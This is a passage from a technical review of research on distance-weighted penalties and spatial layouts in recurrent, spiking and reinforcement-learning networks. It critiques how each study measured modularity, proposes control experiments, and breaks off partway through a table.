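The tasks imitate experiments on rodents and monkeys. On each trial, the network receives directions on two rings of 16 inputs, a fixation signal that drops when the network should respond, and a signal for the current task. Its output is a direction on a ring of outputs. The correct response is the direction of the stimulus in one task and the opposite direction in another. Other tasks require remembering a direction through a delay, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, or responding only if two stimuli match. Many tasks share steps like these, so a network could give each step its own group of neurons and reuse that group across tasks.

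The 400 hidden neurons occupy a 20-by-20 grid, and each can connect to every hidden neuron, including itself. The training minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ (Σ |w| + Σ |b| + A Σ D |w_rec|)

The first two sums are ordinary L1 penalties on all weights and biases. The third adds a distance penalty, but only on the recurrent weights w_rec, which connect hidden neurons. *Growing Brains in Recurrent Neural Networks for Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, a shorter companion abstract by Liu, Khona and colleagues, defines D as the number of rows plus the number of columns between two neurons, divided by 20.

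For the main network, A was 1 and λ was 10⁻⁵. The penalty rate is λ for a neuron's connection to itself, 1.05λ for a connection to the next neuron in its row, and 2.9λ for a connection between opposite corners. This is a 2.9-fold range, compared with 21-fold in the formula experiments. The average rate is about 1.67λ, so setting A to 0 weakens the penalty on recurrent weights by only 40%.

After training, about 100 neurons still mattered for the tasks, and they were concentrated in the middle of the grid. The formula tends to penalise central neurons' connections less, because the average distance to the other neurons is about 0.5 from the centre and 0.95 from a corner.

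Most of the strong recurrent connections were short, with a second peak at a distance of about 0.6. Liu and colleagues think connections between modules probably cause this second peak. However, more pairs of neurons on this grid are exactly 0.6 apart than any other distance, so the number of pairs may explain some of the peak.

### The shuffle test

To group neurons by function, Liu and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's activity varies from trial to trial within each task. A neuron involved in remembering directions, for example, varies a lot in the delay tasks and little in the others. Neurons with similar profiles across the 20 tasks form a functional cluster. The two spatial scores describe how these clusters lie on the grid, and lower is better for both. One is the fraction of isolated neurons, which have no cluster-mate among their eight neighbours, and the other is the average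 spatial size of the clusters.

Suppose 100 important neurons fill a 10-by-10 block and belong to ten equal clusters. About 52% will be isolated if they are placed at random, but none will be if each cluster forms a compact patch.

Liu and colleagues compared each trained network with 10,000 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the positions of the important neurons. The BIMT network scored well below its shuffled copies on both measures, while the L1 and unpenalized networks scored within the range of theirs. Results were similar when the hidden neurons were arranged in a line, with the variance of positions within a cluster as the second measure.

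The description suggests that the test shuffled the important neurons only among themselves. If so, the test also controls for their concentration in the middle of the grid. Shuffling them over the whole grid would make BIMT look better merely because its important neurons are packed together.

### Why the L1 network could not pass

Because of the permutation symmetry, an L1 network's layout is already a random shuffle, so its result was predictable before anyone trained a network.

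Failing the test also does not mean that a network's connections are less modular. All 10,000 shuffled copies of the BIMT network have the same connections as the original, but they score like L1 networks.

BIMT's success offers some indirect evidence about its connections. The distance penalty and the swaps depend only on recurrent weights, so a neuron's function can affect its position only through those weights. The patches most likely formed because neurons with similar functions were strongly connected and moved together. But a cluster could also gather in the middle because its neurons have more total recurrent weight, regardless of which neurons they connect to. The L1 network might also have the same strong connections, but scattered across the grid, where these scores would not show them.

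Rearranging the L1 network's neurons after training and repeating the shuffle test would help settle this. If patches appeared as clearly as in the BIMT network, L1 would already have connected neurons of similar function, and the distance penalty would mainly have added the layout. If no patches appeared after a thorough search of possible arrangements, the two networks would probably differ in their connections. KindXiaoming's public code for BIMT has no notebook for the recurrent experiments, so someone would probably have to retrain the networks first.

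An even simpler check would be to compare the total recurrent weight within the functional clusters with the total between them. Liu and colleagues already had the weights and the cluster labels.

### Functional clusters without modular wiring

A network can solve the 20 tasks without connections between its hidden neurons, a further problem that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022), in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, trained a network in which each hidden neuron had a recurrent connection only to itself. This network learned faster than a fully connected network of the same size and reached the same final performance.

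Such a neuron updates its activity roughly as

new activity = w × old activity + input

A neuron with w close to 1 keeps a running total of its inputs, while one with w close to 0 keeps only the latest input. The trained network contained both kinds. Removing the neurons with w close to 0 did not hurt performance, but removing those with w close to 1 reduced it to chance on every task except two that need no memory. Adding up the inputs is enough to solve these tasks.

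This network still had 12 functional clusters by the same activity measure, even though there was no modular wiring among its hidden neurons to produce them. Khona and colleagues attribute the clusters to the input weights. Related tasks had similar input weights, so neurons responded similarly in those tasks without communicating.

The BIMT network must have used some connections between neurons, because a network with only self-connections has a distance penalty of zero in every layout, so the penalty would not group similar neurons together. An L1 network might rely more on self-connections. If so, rearranging its neurons would produce no patches, but only because training had found a simpler solution.

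A harder set of 84 tasks reduces this problem. Khona and colleagues kept the original 20 tasks and added 24 in which the correct direction shifts with the length of a delay and 40 in which the answer must drift steadily around the ring. Networks with only self-connections never got above 50% on this set, even with about six times as many neurons as the original tasks needed. Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison on these tasks, and BIMT was again well outside the shuffled distribution. This makes it much more plausible that BIMT's patches contain neurons that work together. It does not show whether L1 networks have equally modular wiring, because the spatial scores are the same.

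### Accuracy against sparsity

Liu and colleagues also compared the methods by the lowest error they achieved at each level of sparsity. They measured sparsity in two ways:

- A neuron is active if its variances over all tasks sum to more than 0.001, and the first measure counts the active neurons.
- A connection is active if its weight exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, and the second measure adds up the lengths of the active connections.

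On the 20 tasks, BIMT had a better curve than L1 under both measures when the neurons were arranged in a two-dimensional grid, but only a similar one when they were arranged in a line. The curves were also similar on the 84 tasks, for which Liu and colleagues again used a line. They describe BIMT's performance as superior in their workshop abstract, but this applies only to the grid, and they did not report a grid result for the harder 84 tasks.

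The design of the wiring-length comparison favours BIMT, because the L1 network's neurons are in random positions. Rearranging them before measuring would improve the L1 network's curve without changing any weights.

BIMT's advantage in the number of active neurons is the best evidence in the study that geometry changes the network itself, because that number doesn't depend on layout. I would still be cautious about calling it evidence of modularity. The distance penalty is larger for neurons near the edge, which pushes training to use fewer neurons, whether or not the network is modular. Giving each hidden neuron an arbitrary penalty rate, unrelated to distance, would test whether this fully explains the advantage. The threshold for counting a neuron as active also depends on the scale of activity, so a neuron can fall below it by becoming less active while still serving the same function.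 A network with fewer active neurons also doesn't necessarily have fewer connections.

The line may have shown no advantage because its distance penalty distinguishes less sharply between nearby and distant connections. If the line also held 400 neurons, had a length of 1 and used A = 1, the average penalty per unit of weight would be about 32% higher than within a compact group of nine neurons. On the grid, it is 53% higher. BIMT's advantage on the grid may also have been too small to reappear reliably, but Liu and colleagues do not report its size.

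Liu and colleagues' more modest conclusion, that BIMT produced spatial order without losing accuracy or sparsity relative to L1, holds up well. This is useful for building such a network on a chip, where wire length matters. Training with L1 and rearranging the neurons afterwards would not reduce accuracy either, but it might not make the wires as short.

### Local wiring fixed in advance

The experiments by Khona and colleagues show how much L1 reduces accuracy at different strengths. They trained networks of 2,500 hidden neurons on the 84 tasks. They also trained networks whose neurons sat on a grid and connected only within a fixed radius, measured in grid steps. This limit acts like a distance penalty that is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it. The table gives performance after 10,000 training steps.

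| Training | Performance | Nonzero recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71% | 6,250,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁷ | 71% | 1,520,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 73% | 687,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 72% | 181,000 |
| L1, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 59% | 65,100 |
| Local connections only, radius 6 | 80% | 282,000 |
| Local connections only, radius 10 | 82% | 792,000 |

At λ = 10⁻⁵, L1 removed 97% of the recurrent weights with no loss of performance. Increasing λ tenfold removed most of the remaining weights but lowered performance by 13 percentage points. BIMT's ability to make networks sparse without losing accuracy is therefore less remarkable than it sounds, since L1 can do that too.

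The networks with local connections were 7 to 9 points ahead of the best L1 network, but most of this advantage apparently came from starting sparse rather than from geometry. Networks with random connections, fixed in advance and equally sparse, did almost as well. When Khona and colleagues varied the mix of local and random connections while keeping their total number constant, performance was about the same after 1,000 steps, and entirely local wiring was slightly ahead after 2,000. These figures describe performance partway through training, so they are better evidence about learning speed than about final accuracy.

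### Measuring the connections directly

Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, trained recurrent networks on the same 20 tasks and calculated Q, the score missing from *Growing Brains*. They calculated it from the absolute recurrent weights, using a version of the formula that accounts for the direction of each connection.

In one experiment, some networks of 84 hidden neurons started with no recurrent connections and gained 10 every 500 batches of training, up to 800. Others had all 800 from the start. Gradual growth raised modularity (Q) whether new connections favoured short distances, were placed at random without regard to distance, or followed a mixture of the two rules. Both kinds of network ended with 800 connections, so the number of connections can't explain the difference.

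Training on more tasks also raised Q in networks of 16 or 25 hidden neurons, but there was no clear relationship in networks of 64. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* similarly reports that learning several tasks increases modularity most when the tasks exceed the network's capacity, and that introducing them one after another increases it further. Liu and colleagues' networks had 400 hidden neurons and learned all 20 tasks together, so the tasks may have done little to make the wiring modular. A better test for a difference between BIMT and L1 would use a smaller network and compare Q at equal sparsity and accuracy.

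## Recurrent and spiking networks with space in the penalty

Some neuroscientists have also put distance into the penalty of recurrent networks, and they did measure how modular the connections were. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues began this work in 2023 with the spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN), described in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), this very simplified model of a brain developed some characteristics of human brains under physical constraints.

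The seRNN's penalty has one more factor than a distance-weighted penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ |w| d c

Here d is the straight-line distance between two neurons. The other factor, c, is their *communicability*, which measures how readily a signal can spread between them along all routes, with longer routes counting for less. To calculate it, the program divides each weight by the square root of the product of the total strengths of the two neurons it connects. It then adds the direct connection, half of the two-step routes, a sixth of the three-step routes, and so on.

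An seRNN therefore adds both distance and communicability terms to the L1 penalty. Sheeran and colleagues separated the two effects by also training networks with each term alone.

### What the extra factor does

Their networks have 100 neurons, evenly spaced in a 5 by 5 by 4 box. The table below applies the four formulas to such a box, assuming neighbours are one unit apart and every pair of neurons has a connection of weight 1. The last column shows the effect of splitting the network into ten separate groups of ten neighbouring neurons, each in a flat 5 by 2 block.

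| Penalty | Average rate at λ = 1 | Cost after splitting, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Distance only | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| Communicability only | 0.017 | 0.96 |
| Distance and communicability (seRNN) | 0.053 | 0.63 |

At equal λ, the seRNN's penalty starts out about 19 times weaker than L1, while the distance-only penalty is three times stronger. Setting A to 0 in BIMT causes a similar but smaller mismatch in average penalty.

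Communicability also removes most of the incentive to delete connections. The split deletes 91% of them, which lowers the L1 penalty by the same share. Under communicability alone, the penalty barely changes, because each surviving connection carries a larger share of its neurons' strength and its c rises from 0.017 to 0.18. The distance factor restores some of the incentive, but the seRNN formula still rewards this split less than L1 does. The example holds weight sizes fixed, whereas training changes them, but the formula alone gives little reason to expect seRNNs to be more modular than L1 networks.

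### Two tasks and two kinds of neuron

For each penalty, Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 rate networks, whose neurons output continuous numbers, and 100 spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses when an internal voltage passes a threshold. They gradually raised the penalty's strength from one network to the next.

The rate networks learned a small navigation task. A goal appears in one of the four corners of a 3-by-3 grid for 20 time steps and disappears for 10. The network then sees two possible moves for 20 steps and must choose the one that ends closer to the goal. The spiking networks learned to recognize spoken digits from zero to nine in English and German (20 classes). A model of the inner ear had converted the recordings into spikes.

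Sheeran and colleagues present rate networks that reached more than 90% accuracy and spiking networks that reached more than 45%. They put chance at 25% and 5%, respectively. The 90% and 45% cutoffs exclude networks that failed to learn, but accuracy could still differ between methods, and it could differ widely among the spiking networks.

In both settings, seRNNs ended training with a higher Q than L1 networks. L1 networks also became more modular as they learned, so here too a uniform penalty accounts for some of the modularity. The main results include Q only for these two methods, so distance, communicability or their combination could be responsible for the gap.

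Self-connections might also contribute. A neuron is at distance zero from itself, so the seRNN and distance-only penalties do not penalize self-connections, while L1 penalizes them like any other connection. A self-connection always lies inside a group, which raises Q. In the extreme case, a network of 100 neurons connected only to themselves, with equal weights, has a Q of 0.99. The navigation task requires remembering the goal through a delay, and Khona and colleagues' networks showed that self-connections can provide such a memory. Sheeran and colleagues do not mention removing self-connections before calculating Q. Recalculating Q without them would be an easy check.

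### Whether low entropy is an achievement

Sheeran and colleagues' main argument concerns *weight entropy*, which measures how evenly a network's total weight is spread over its connections. Apart from a constant factor, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is one connection's share of the total weight. If 10,000 connections are equally strong, H is 13.3 bits. If only 1,000 of them remain, it is 10.0 bits, and it falls further if a few of those are much stronger than the rest.

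The seRNNs had lower weight entropy than the L1 networks. Among the seRNNs, the most modular networks had the lowest entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that L1 can lead to many modular arrangements, while spatial embedding restricts networks to a small, specific set of them. The networks trained with distance alone had the lowest entropy of all four groups, so distance is probably the main reason for the seRNNs' lower entropy.

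This is a real difference between the methods, but weight entropy can't support the whole conclusion because it depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which neurons they connect. If we randomly reassigned the weights in a low-entropy seRNN to pairs of neurons, the modules would vanish and the entropy would stay the same. Low entropy therefore means that a few connections hold much of the weight, not that those connections form modules or that different training runs arrive at the same modules. To test whether different runs do, one could train many networks from different random starts and compare their groupings of neurons, for example with the adjusted Rand index.

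Low entropy also follows almost directly from unequal penalty rates. Suppose two connections are equally useful, and the task loss from the earlier one-weight example would set both weights to 1 without a penalty. A uniform rate of 0.3 shrinks both weights to 0.7, and their entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two connections. Rates of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same average but leave weights of 0.9 and 0.5, which lowers the entropy to 0.94 bits. The entropy drops because the penalty treats the two connections differently, not because the task or the network has become more organized.

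A control that assigned the same set of distances to connections at random would show how much of the effect depends on space, because the penalty rates would no longer correspond to positions in a box. If entropy fell as far as before, the drop would mostly reflect the unequal rates. If the true distances still gave a higher Q, that would be evidence that geometry helps to form modules.

Length and weight are only weakly linked in the example network that Sheeran and colleagues show. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. By the end, a linear relationship with length accounts for about 8% of the variation in weight, and the task, communicability and chance must explain the rest.

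Lower entropy could still be useful. A network whose weight is concentrated in few connections is easier to prune and may be easier to study, and one whose weight is concentrated in short connections would be cheaper to build on a chip. Sheeran and colleagues did not prune the networks or look for circuits, which would have tested the first two benefits. They did plot entropy against total weight, and the seRNNs had much lower entropy than the L1 networks even after accounting for total weight. Plotting Q against total weight would come closer to a matched comparison of modularity.

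### A difference that layout cannot explain

The best evidence in this study that space changes the connections comes from the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. When a signal passes through these weights repeatedly, some patterns of activity grow, some fade and some oscillate. In a simplified linear network, the size of each eigenvalue shows how fast a pattern grows or fades, and any imaginary part shows how fast it oscillates. Renumbering or moving the neurons doesn't change the eigenvalues.

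As the penalty grew stronger, the imaginary parts of the seRNNs' eigenvalues shrank towards zero, which did not happen in the L1 networks. The seRNNs' largest eigenvalue was also slightly smaller, and their eigenvalues were more varied. Sheeran and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the shrinking imaginary parts. The distance between two neurons is the same in both directions, so the two connections between them tend to survive or disappear together. This makes the weight matrix more symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues.

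However, symmetric wiring doesn't have to be modular, since overlapping local connections can be symmetric too. Unpenalized self-connections could also produce real eigenvalues, since a diagonal matrix is symmetric. Sheeran and colleagues compare the two methods at the same percentage of the maximum penalty strength they tested, which doesn't guarantee equal accuracy or sparsity.

### When positions also set delays

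In all these networks, position affects only the penalty. In the spiking networks of Mészáros and colleagues, it also affects timing, because a signal takes longer to travel between neurons that are farther apart. Training moves the neurons to find useful delays. Exchanging the positions of two neurons would change when their signals arrive, and therefore what the network computes. So, unlike an ordinary L1 network, such a network could not be trained without positions and given a layout afterwards.

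The networks have 128 hidden neurons in a plane and learn the same spoken digits. Learning a separate delay for every possible connection would take 16,384 parameters, while learning the neurons' positions takes only 256. Networks with learned positions were still about as accurate as those with separately learned delays.

Mészáros and colleagues compared three versions, each with 20 random starts at every penalty strength.

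| Network | Signal delays | Penalty on recurrent weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-spatial | Learned separately for each connection | Uniform L1 |
| Spatial | Set by the neurons' learned positions | Uniform L1 |
| Spatial + cost | Set by the neurons' learned positions | Distance-weighted |

Both spatial versions have positions and delays that depend on those positions, so comparing them shows the effect of the distance penalty. The non-spatial and spatial versions both use the uniform penalty, so comparing them shows the effect of space itself. Comparing the non-spatial version with spatial + cost would mix the two effects.

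The program divides distances by their average and uses the distance-weighted penalty to adjust the weights but not the neurons' positions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by moving two strongly connected neurons closer together, even if their signals then arrived at a less useful time.

With the distance cost, modularity kept rising as the penalty grew stronger. In both versions with uniform L1, it rose somewhat but peaked before the strongest penalty. Because the two spatial versions differ only in the distance cost, this is better evidence for an effect of geometry than the comparison between L1 networks and seRNNs.

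The accuracy results complicate this finding. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy and left fewer connections. At the strongest setting, Mészáros and colleagues could prune every recurrent connection from both L1 versions without losing accuracy, so those networks were no longer using them. The modularity score at that strength is computed from leftover weights that do nothing, so the L1 networks could hardly have shown useful modules there.

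At equal λ, the distance-weighted penalty is also weaker on a network that has kept mostly short connections, as in the worked example. The L1 networks may have collapsed at a λ where the distance-weighted networks still had useful connections. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would avoid this problem.

Dead connections may also explain why weight entropy rose in both L1 versions when the penalty was strong, even though uniform L1 should concentrate weight in fewer connections and so lower entropy. The distance-weighted networks had the lowest entropy. If training has shrunk every recurrent weight to a similar tiny size, the total is spread evenly and entropy is high. This might also have happened in some of Sheeran and colleagues' modular, high-entropy L1 networks, particularly the spiking ones, whose neurons retain some memory of past input without recurrent connections. Pruning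 the networks before measuring them would show whether it did.

### Clustering, wiring and pruning

Uniform L1 raised another structural measure, the *clustering coefficient*, more than the distance cost did. This coefficient is high when two neurons that share a partner also connect to each other. Stronger penalties raised it in all three versions, and the spatial network with uniform L1 scored especially high. Mészáros and colleagues divided each network's clustering by that of copies with randomly shuffled weights, but they did not control their modularity score this way.

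Dividing by the clustering of shuffled copies overcorrects for sparsity, so the ratio doesn't show that the distance cost loses its advantage once sparsity is controlled for. If weights are either present or absent, a random network's clustering is about equal to the fraction of connections it keeps. A network with 10% of its connections can therefore score at most about 10 on the ratio, while one with 1% can score up to about 100. The L1 networks might score higher just because they are sparser. High clustering also doesn't require separate modules, since overlapping neighbourhoods contain many triangles too.

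The distance cost also gave the most efficient wiring relative to the lowest and highest possible totals. A perfect score requires the strongest weights to lie on the shortest connections, which would usually mean changing which neurons connect as well as where they sit. The score therefore doesn't separate layout from connections, and the result mostly confirms that penalizing long connections shortens the wiring.

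Mészáros and colleagues also trained networks with no penalty and then removed the longest 5% to 30% of their connections. The spatial networks lost less accuracy than the non-spatial ones. Removing random or small weights instead affected both kinds of network similarly. This suggests that the spatial networks relied more on short connections, although nothing in their training discouraged long ones.

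The spatial networks' modularity (Q) also rose faster with pruning than that of the non-spatial networks, which behaved like a randomly connected network. Pruning removed the same share of connections from each, so unequal sparsity can't explain the difference. But geometry can explain it without any learning. Suppose neurons are scattered evenly over a square and every pair is connected. Removing the longest 30% of connections and dividing the square down the middle gives a Q of about 0.12, while removing a random 30% leaves Q near zero for the same division. Mészáros and colleagues used a random network without positions as their baseline. A better baseline would place the neurons at random in the plane and remove their longest connections.

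The neurons' positions also appeared to reflect their function. Inputs for similar sound frequencies sent their strongest connections to neurons in similar places. A statistical model could predict a hidden neuron's position from its input weights, and its predictions fit best when the distance penalty was strong. The fit is hard to judge because there are only 128 neurons, each with 700 input weights, so a flexible enough model could fit even random positions well. Mészáros and colleagues do not mention testing the model on neurons left out of the fitting. They acknowledge that the precise roles of the clusters remain unclear.

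### Real, artificial and absent coordinates

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, used neuron coordinates measured in a mouse, whereas the coordinates in the other studies are invented or learned. The MICrONS dataset records the positions, connections and activity of neurons in the visual cortex, and their main results use 312 neurons from one part of it. They trained recurrent networks of the same size with the real positions, with positions on an artificial grid, or with none.

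The networks learned three tasks: the navigation task from the seRNN work, picking the stronger of two noisy signals, and remembering whether to respond or do nothing. The table covers five of the six versions that started from ordinary random weights, with 20 runs each. The sixth used real distances and an extra penalty term that pushed the network's communicability toward the mouse's, and it did about as well as real distance alone. Every version used λ = 0.3.

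| Factors in the penalty besides weight | Navigation | Noisy signals | Respond or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform L1) | 62.5% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Grid distance | 62.8% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Real distance | 78.7% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Grid distance and communicability | 62.4% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Real distance and communicability | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |

Real coordinates helped in some cases, unlike grid coordinates, which never did. But the first three versions learned nothing on the last two tasks, where guessing is right half the time. The navigation scores of about 62.5% are also poor, because a network that ignores the goal and picks one of the two available moves would be right about half the time. Sheeran and colleagues' L1 networks passed 90% on essentially the same task. The most likely explanation is that a strength of 0.3 was too high for the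 L1 network here.

Studies of accuracy at different penalty strengths support the same conclusion. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) reports that modularity rose with λ in spatially constrained recurrent networks of several sizes, and that values between 0.05 and 0.10 gave sparse, modular networks without hurting performance. Different code may scale λ differently, so these values are only a rough guide. Shakiba and colleagues chose 0.3 in pilot experiments and used it for every version. They report that moderate changes did not alter the overall pattern.

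The same λ does not give the L1, real-distance and grid-distance versions equally strong penalties. Shakiba and colleagues rescaled the real coordinates so that each axis runs from 0 to 1. If the neurons filled that box evenly, their average distance would be about 0.66, and the penalty would be about a third weaker than L1. The methods section does not describe rescaling the grid. If grid neighbours were one unit apart in a box about seven neurons wide, the average grid distance would be about 4.6, and the penalty would be about seven times as strong as with real distances. Rescaling each axis separately can also distort the real arrangement if the neurons spread farther in one direction than another.

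The navigation average of 78.7% probably combines runs that failed with runs that solved the task. For some other versions, Shakiba and colleagues report median accuracies of 62.8% and 100%. If each run with real distances either got stuck near 62.7% or solved the task completely, about 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, which fits the width of the reported confidence interval well. Two supplementary batches of runs averaged 72.3% and 67.3%, which would mean about 5 and 3 successes. None of the L1 or grid-distance runs appears to have succeeded in any batch. The advantage of real distances is therefore probably real at this λ, but a slightly weaker penalty could easily allow some of the failed runs to succeed.

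Communicability weakens the penalty much more. In an evenly connected network of 312 neurons, it cuts the average rate about 180-fold, which could explain why the version with real distance and communicability learned the other two tasks. The weaker penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the grid version with communicability also had a much weaker penalty and still failed. The difference between these two versions is the study's best evidence that real geometry matters, provided the grid and real distances were on the same scale.

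A network's starting weights mattered more than its neurons' positions. Shakiba and colleagues also set starting weights from the recorded activity of the mouse's neurons. With those weights and the extra communicability term, even networks on the artificial grid reached 96%, 86% and 93% on the three tasks. Permuting the starting weights so that they no longer matched the neurons' positions made no significant difference.

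Shakiba and colleagues measured modularity more fairly than most. Before calculating Q, they kept only the strongest 10% of connections in every network, ignored their weights and removed self-connections. Networks that combined real distances with direct communicability scored about 0.4 to 0.5. They report a Q of about 0.1 for most of the networks without those features or without the activity-based starting weights. Each neuron keeps at least 31 links on average, so the rough 1/√d rule predicts a Q of 0.13 to 0.18 for a random graph, and a score of 0.1 is therefore no evidence of modules.

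Equal numbers of connections rule out the usual bias of Q towards sparse graphs. But the comparison is still between networks that mostly learned their tasks and networks that mostly didn't. If an overly strong penalty left fewer than 10% of the weights doing anything, the strongest 10% would include many that are just noise, making the graph look more random. Repeating the measurement on L1 networks trained at a lower λ would show whether uniform sparsity produces so little structure.

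Real coordinates are more clearly useful when the goal is to model a particular brain. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded recurrent networks predicted activity measured in brain scans, and only when the brain regions were in their true arrangement. The units in an L1 network have no positions to match to those regions.

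## Policy networks for grid navigation

The recurrent and spiking studies mostly compared penalties at the same λ, so their networks could also differ in accuracy and sparsity. Soligo and colleagues chose penalty strengths so that networks with and without distance weighting performed similarly on the task, then measured modularity with scores that ignore positions. Their ablation is the closest to a matched comparison of all the experiments on this question.

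*Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent's *policy network* takes in its current situation and gives a probability for each possible action. Soligo and colleagues described a first version of the method in a January preprint. In June they posted a thorough revision under its present title, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. The two versions use different penalties, and only the later one reports scores for the ablation.

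### A task with two axes

The preprint uses one task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. An agent, a goal and three balls start on random squares of a 4-by-4 grid. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and each ball moves one square at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The episode ends with no reward if the agent collides with a ball or runs out of time after 100 steps. The network's eight inputs are the horizontal and vertical positions of the goal and the balls relative to the agent, and it has one output for each of the four moves.

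The conference version has three tasks, including one called Go-to-Key, and extends the grid to three dimensions. It also shrinks the policy network from two hidden layers of 64 neurons to two of 32.

In the preprint's drawings, the network separated into two parallel parts as λ rose. One part connected mainly to the horizontal positions and the left and right moves, and the other to the vertical positions and the up and down moves. The separation appeared in the second and third blocks of weights, but the first block still mixed horizontal and vertical inputs. Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks also had shared early layers and specialized later ones, although the neurons in those networks had no spatial positions.

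The task gives good reason to expect some mixing of horizontal and vertical information. The agent can find the goal by treating each axis separately, since it should move right if the goal is to its right, whatever the vertical distance. Avoiding a ball requires both coordinates. A ball one column to the right blocks a move to the right if it is in the agent's row, but is harmless if it is two rows up. A module that received only horizontal positions couldn't distinguish these cases. Complete separation should therefore reduce reward under any penalty, whether or not it is distance-weighted.

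### A penalty that spares large weights

The preprint's penalty has the same form as BIMT's, length times absolute weight, together with neuron swapping for the ten most strongly connected neurons in each hidden layer. In the conference version, Soligo and colleagues changed it to

total loss = task loss + λ Σ (d − d_s) log(|w| + 1)

where d is a connection's length and d_s is the constant that they subtract from every length. The pull toward zero on a weight is

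λ (d − d_s) / (1 + |w|)

For a weight near zero, this pull is the same as under a distance-weighted L1 penalty. It is half as strong for a weight of 1 and a fifth as strong for a weight of 4. The logarithmic penalty therefore removes weak connections about as readily as L1 does, but distorts strong ones less. In the earlier one-weight example, with a penalty rate of 0.5, both penalties remove a weight that the task would set at 0.3. If the task would set the weight at 2, L1 shrinks it to 1.5 and the logarithmic penalty shrinks it only to 1.82.

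Distance also matters less for strong connections, because the whole penalty is divided by 1 + |w|. Distance therefore mainly influences which weak connections survive.

The networks are then pruned and trained further without a penalty, so the final reward mostly reflects the effect of removing connections. In an ordinary L1 network that finishes training with the penalty still on, shrinkage of the remaining weights would also lower the reward.

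### Removing distance and swapping separately

The networks in the ablation with distance weighting have λ between 0.005 and 0.1. For those without it, Soligo and colleagues chose values a tenth as large, between 0.0005 and 0.01, to give similar returns (average total reward per episode).

This adjustment also nearly equalizes the average penalty. With d_s at 0.95, a distance-weighted network at λ = 0.005 has an average rate of about 0.00063, and the matching uniform network has a rate of 0.0005. By the end of training, the distance-weighted network may have the lower average rate, because its vertical connections each have a rate of only 0.00025.

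The uniform networks appear to keep the logarithm, so their penalty is not strictly L1. This makes the ablation a cleaner test of distance, because nothing else changes, but slightly weaker evidence about the plain L1 penalty that most people would use.

| Measure | Effect of distance weighting | Effect of neuron swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Module isolation | Raises it, by less as the penalty grows stronger | Raises it, by less as the penalty grows stronger |
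| Agreement of weight and activity groupings (ARI) | Raises it, by more as the penalty grows stronger | Does not raise it |
| Sparsity at a given return | Lowers it | Raises it, making up for the loss from distance weighting |

The isolation result suggests that uniform sparsity accounts for much of the isolation. Soligo and colleagues suggest that a strong enough penalty forces the network into separate pathways even without distance weighting, so distance weighting adds little. This is plausible because Shi and colleagues found selective subnetworks using L1 without positions, although their result shows only that individual weights specialize, not that pathways separate.

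Swapping can only affect isolation through the distance penalty, so its contribution here fits the worked example's prediction that the two do more together.

The ARI result is harder to attribute to sparsity, because at equal returns the distance-weighted networks kept more connections than the uniform ones. If sparsity explained the scores, the uniform networks should have scored higher. This is the best evidence in these studies that distance weighting changes which neurons a network connects in a way related to function.

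However, the gap in ARI might also widen because a strongly penalized uniform network breaks into several small pathways that do the same job. Suppose twelve neurons fall into two groups of six by activity, but their weights form four separate groups of three, two inside each activity group. Isolation is a perfect 1 because no weight crosses between groups, but the ARI is only 0.42 because the weights divide neurons that respond together. The uniform network's isolation would then catch up as the penalty grew while its ARI fell behind, as in the ablation. Distance weighting would still help by keeping related pathways joined, but it wouldn't separate different functions any better than a uniform penalty does. The number and sizes of the groups in each network would show whether this happened.

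The way the groups are found also makes the scores harder to interpret. Plain Louvain tends to cut deep modules into shorter pieces, so Soligo and colleagues extended it with a measure called correlation alignment. They chose groupings that score well on isolation and ARI combined, then used the same two scores to judge the networks. Such a search will find some agreement by chance, and it may find more in a network that can be divided in more ways. ARI on Go-to-Key did not rise with plain Louvain groupings, so at least part of the improvement depends on the detection method.

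I don't think this explains away the ablation, since the same search ran on every network and found no ARI benefit from swapping. But it makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. Running the search on copies with shuffled weights, as Filan and colleagues did for n-cut, would show how high isolation and ARI can get at each sparsity level without any learned organization.

### What the preprint's drawings add

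The preprint's own ablation has one drawing each for L1, L1 + swapping, L1 + distance, and L1 with both. Soligo and colleagues found that only the full method gave a clear visual separation into two modules.

Layout could explain most of this. The drawing for L1 + swapping is the informative one because it comes close to the fairer test of readability from the worked example. It still looked less clearly modular than the network with distance weighting, which is a hint that the connections themselves differ. But four drawings can't show how much networks vary between random starts, and swapping the ten strongest of 64 neurons may not have found a good layout.

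### More geometry is not always better

The constant d_s controls how strongly the penalty depends on distance. Subtracting it from each length leaves the differences between lengths unchanged but makes them larger in relative terms. The table, calculated from the formula, gives the rates at λ = 1 for a weight near zero.

| d_s | Vertical connection | Full-width connection | Ratio | Average over all connections |
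|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
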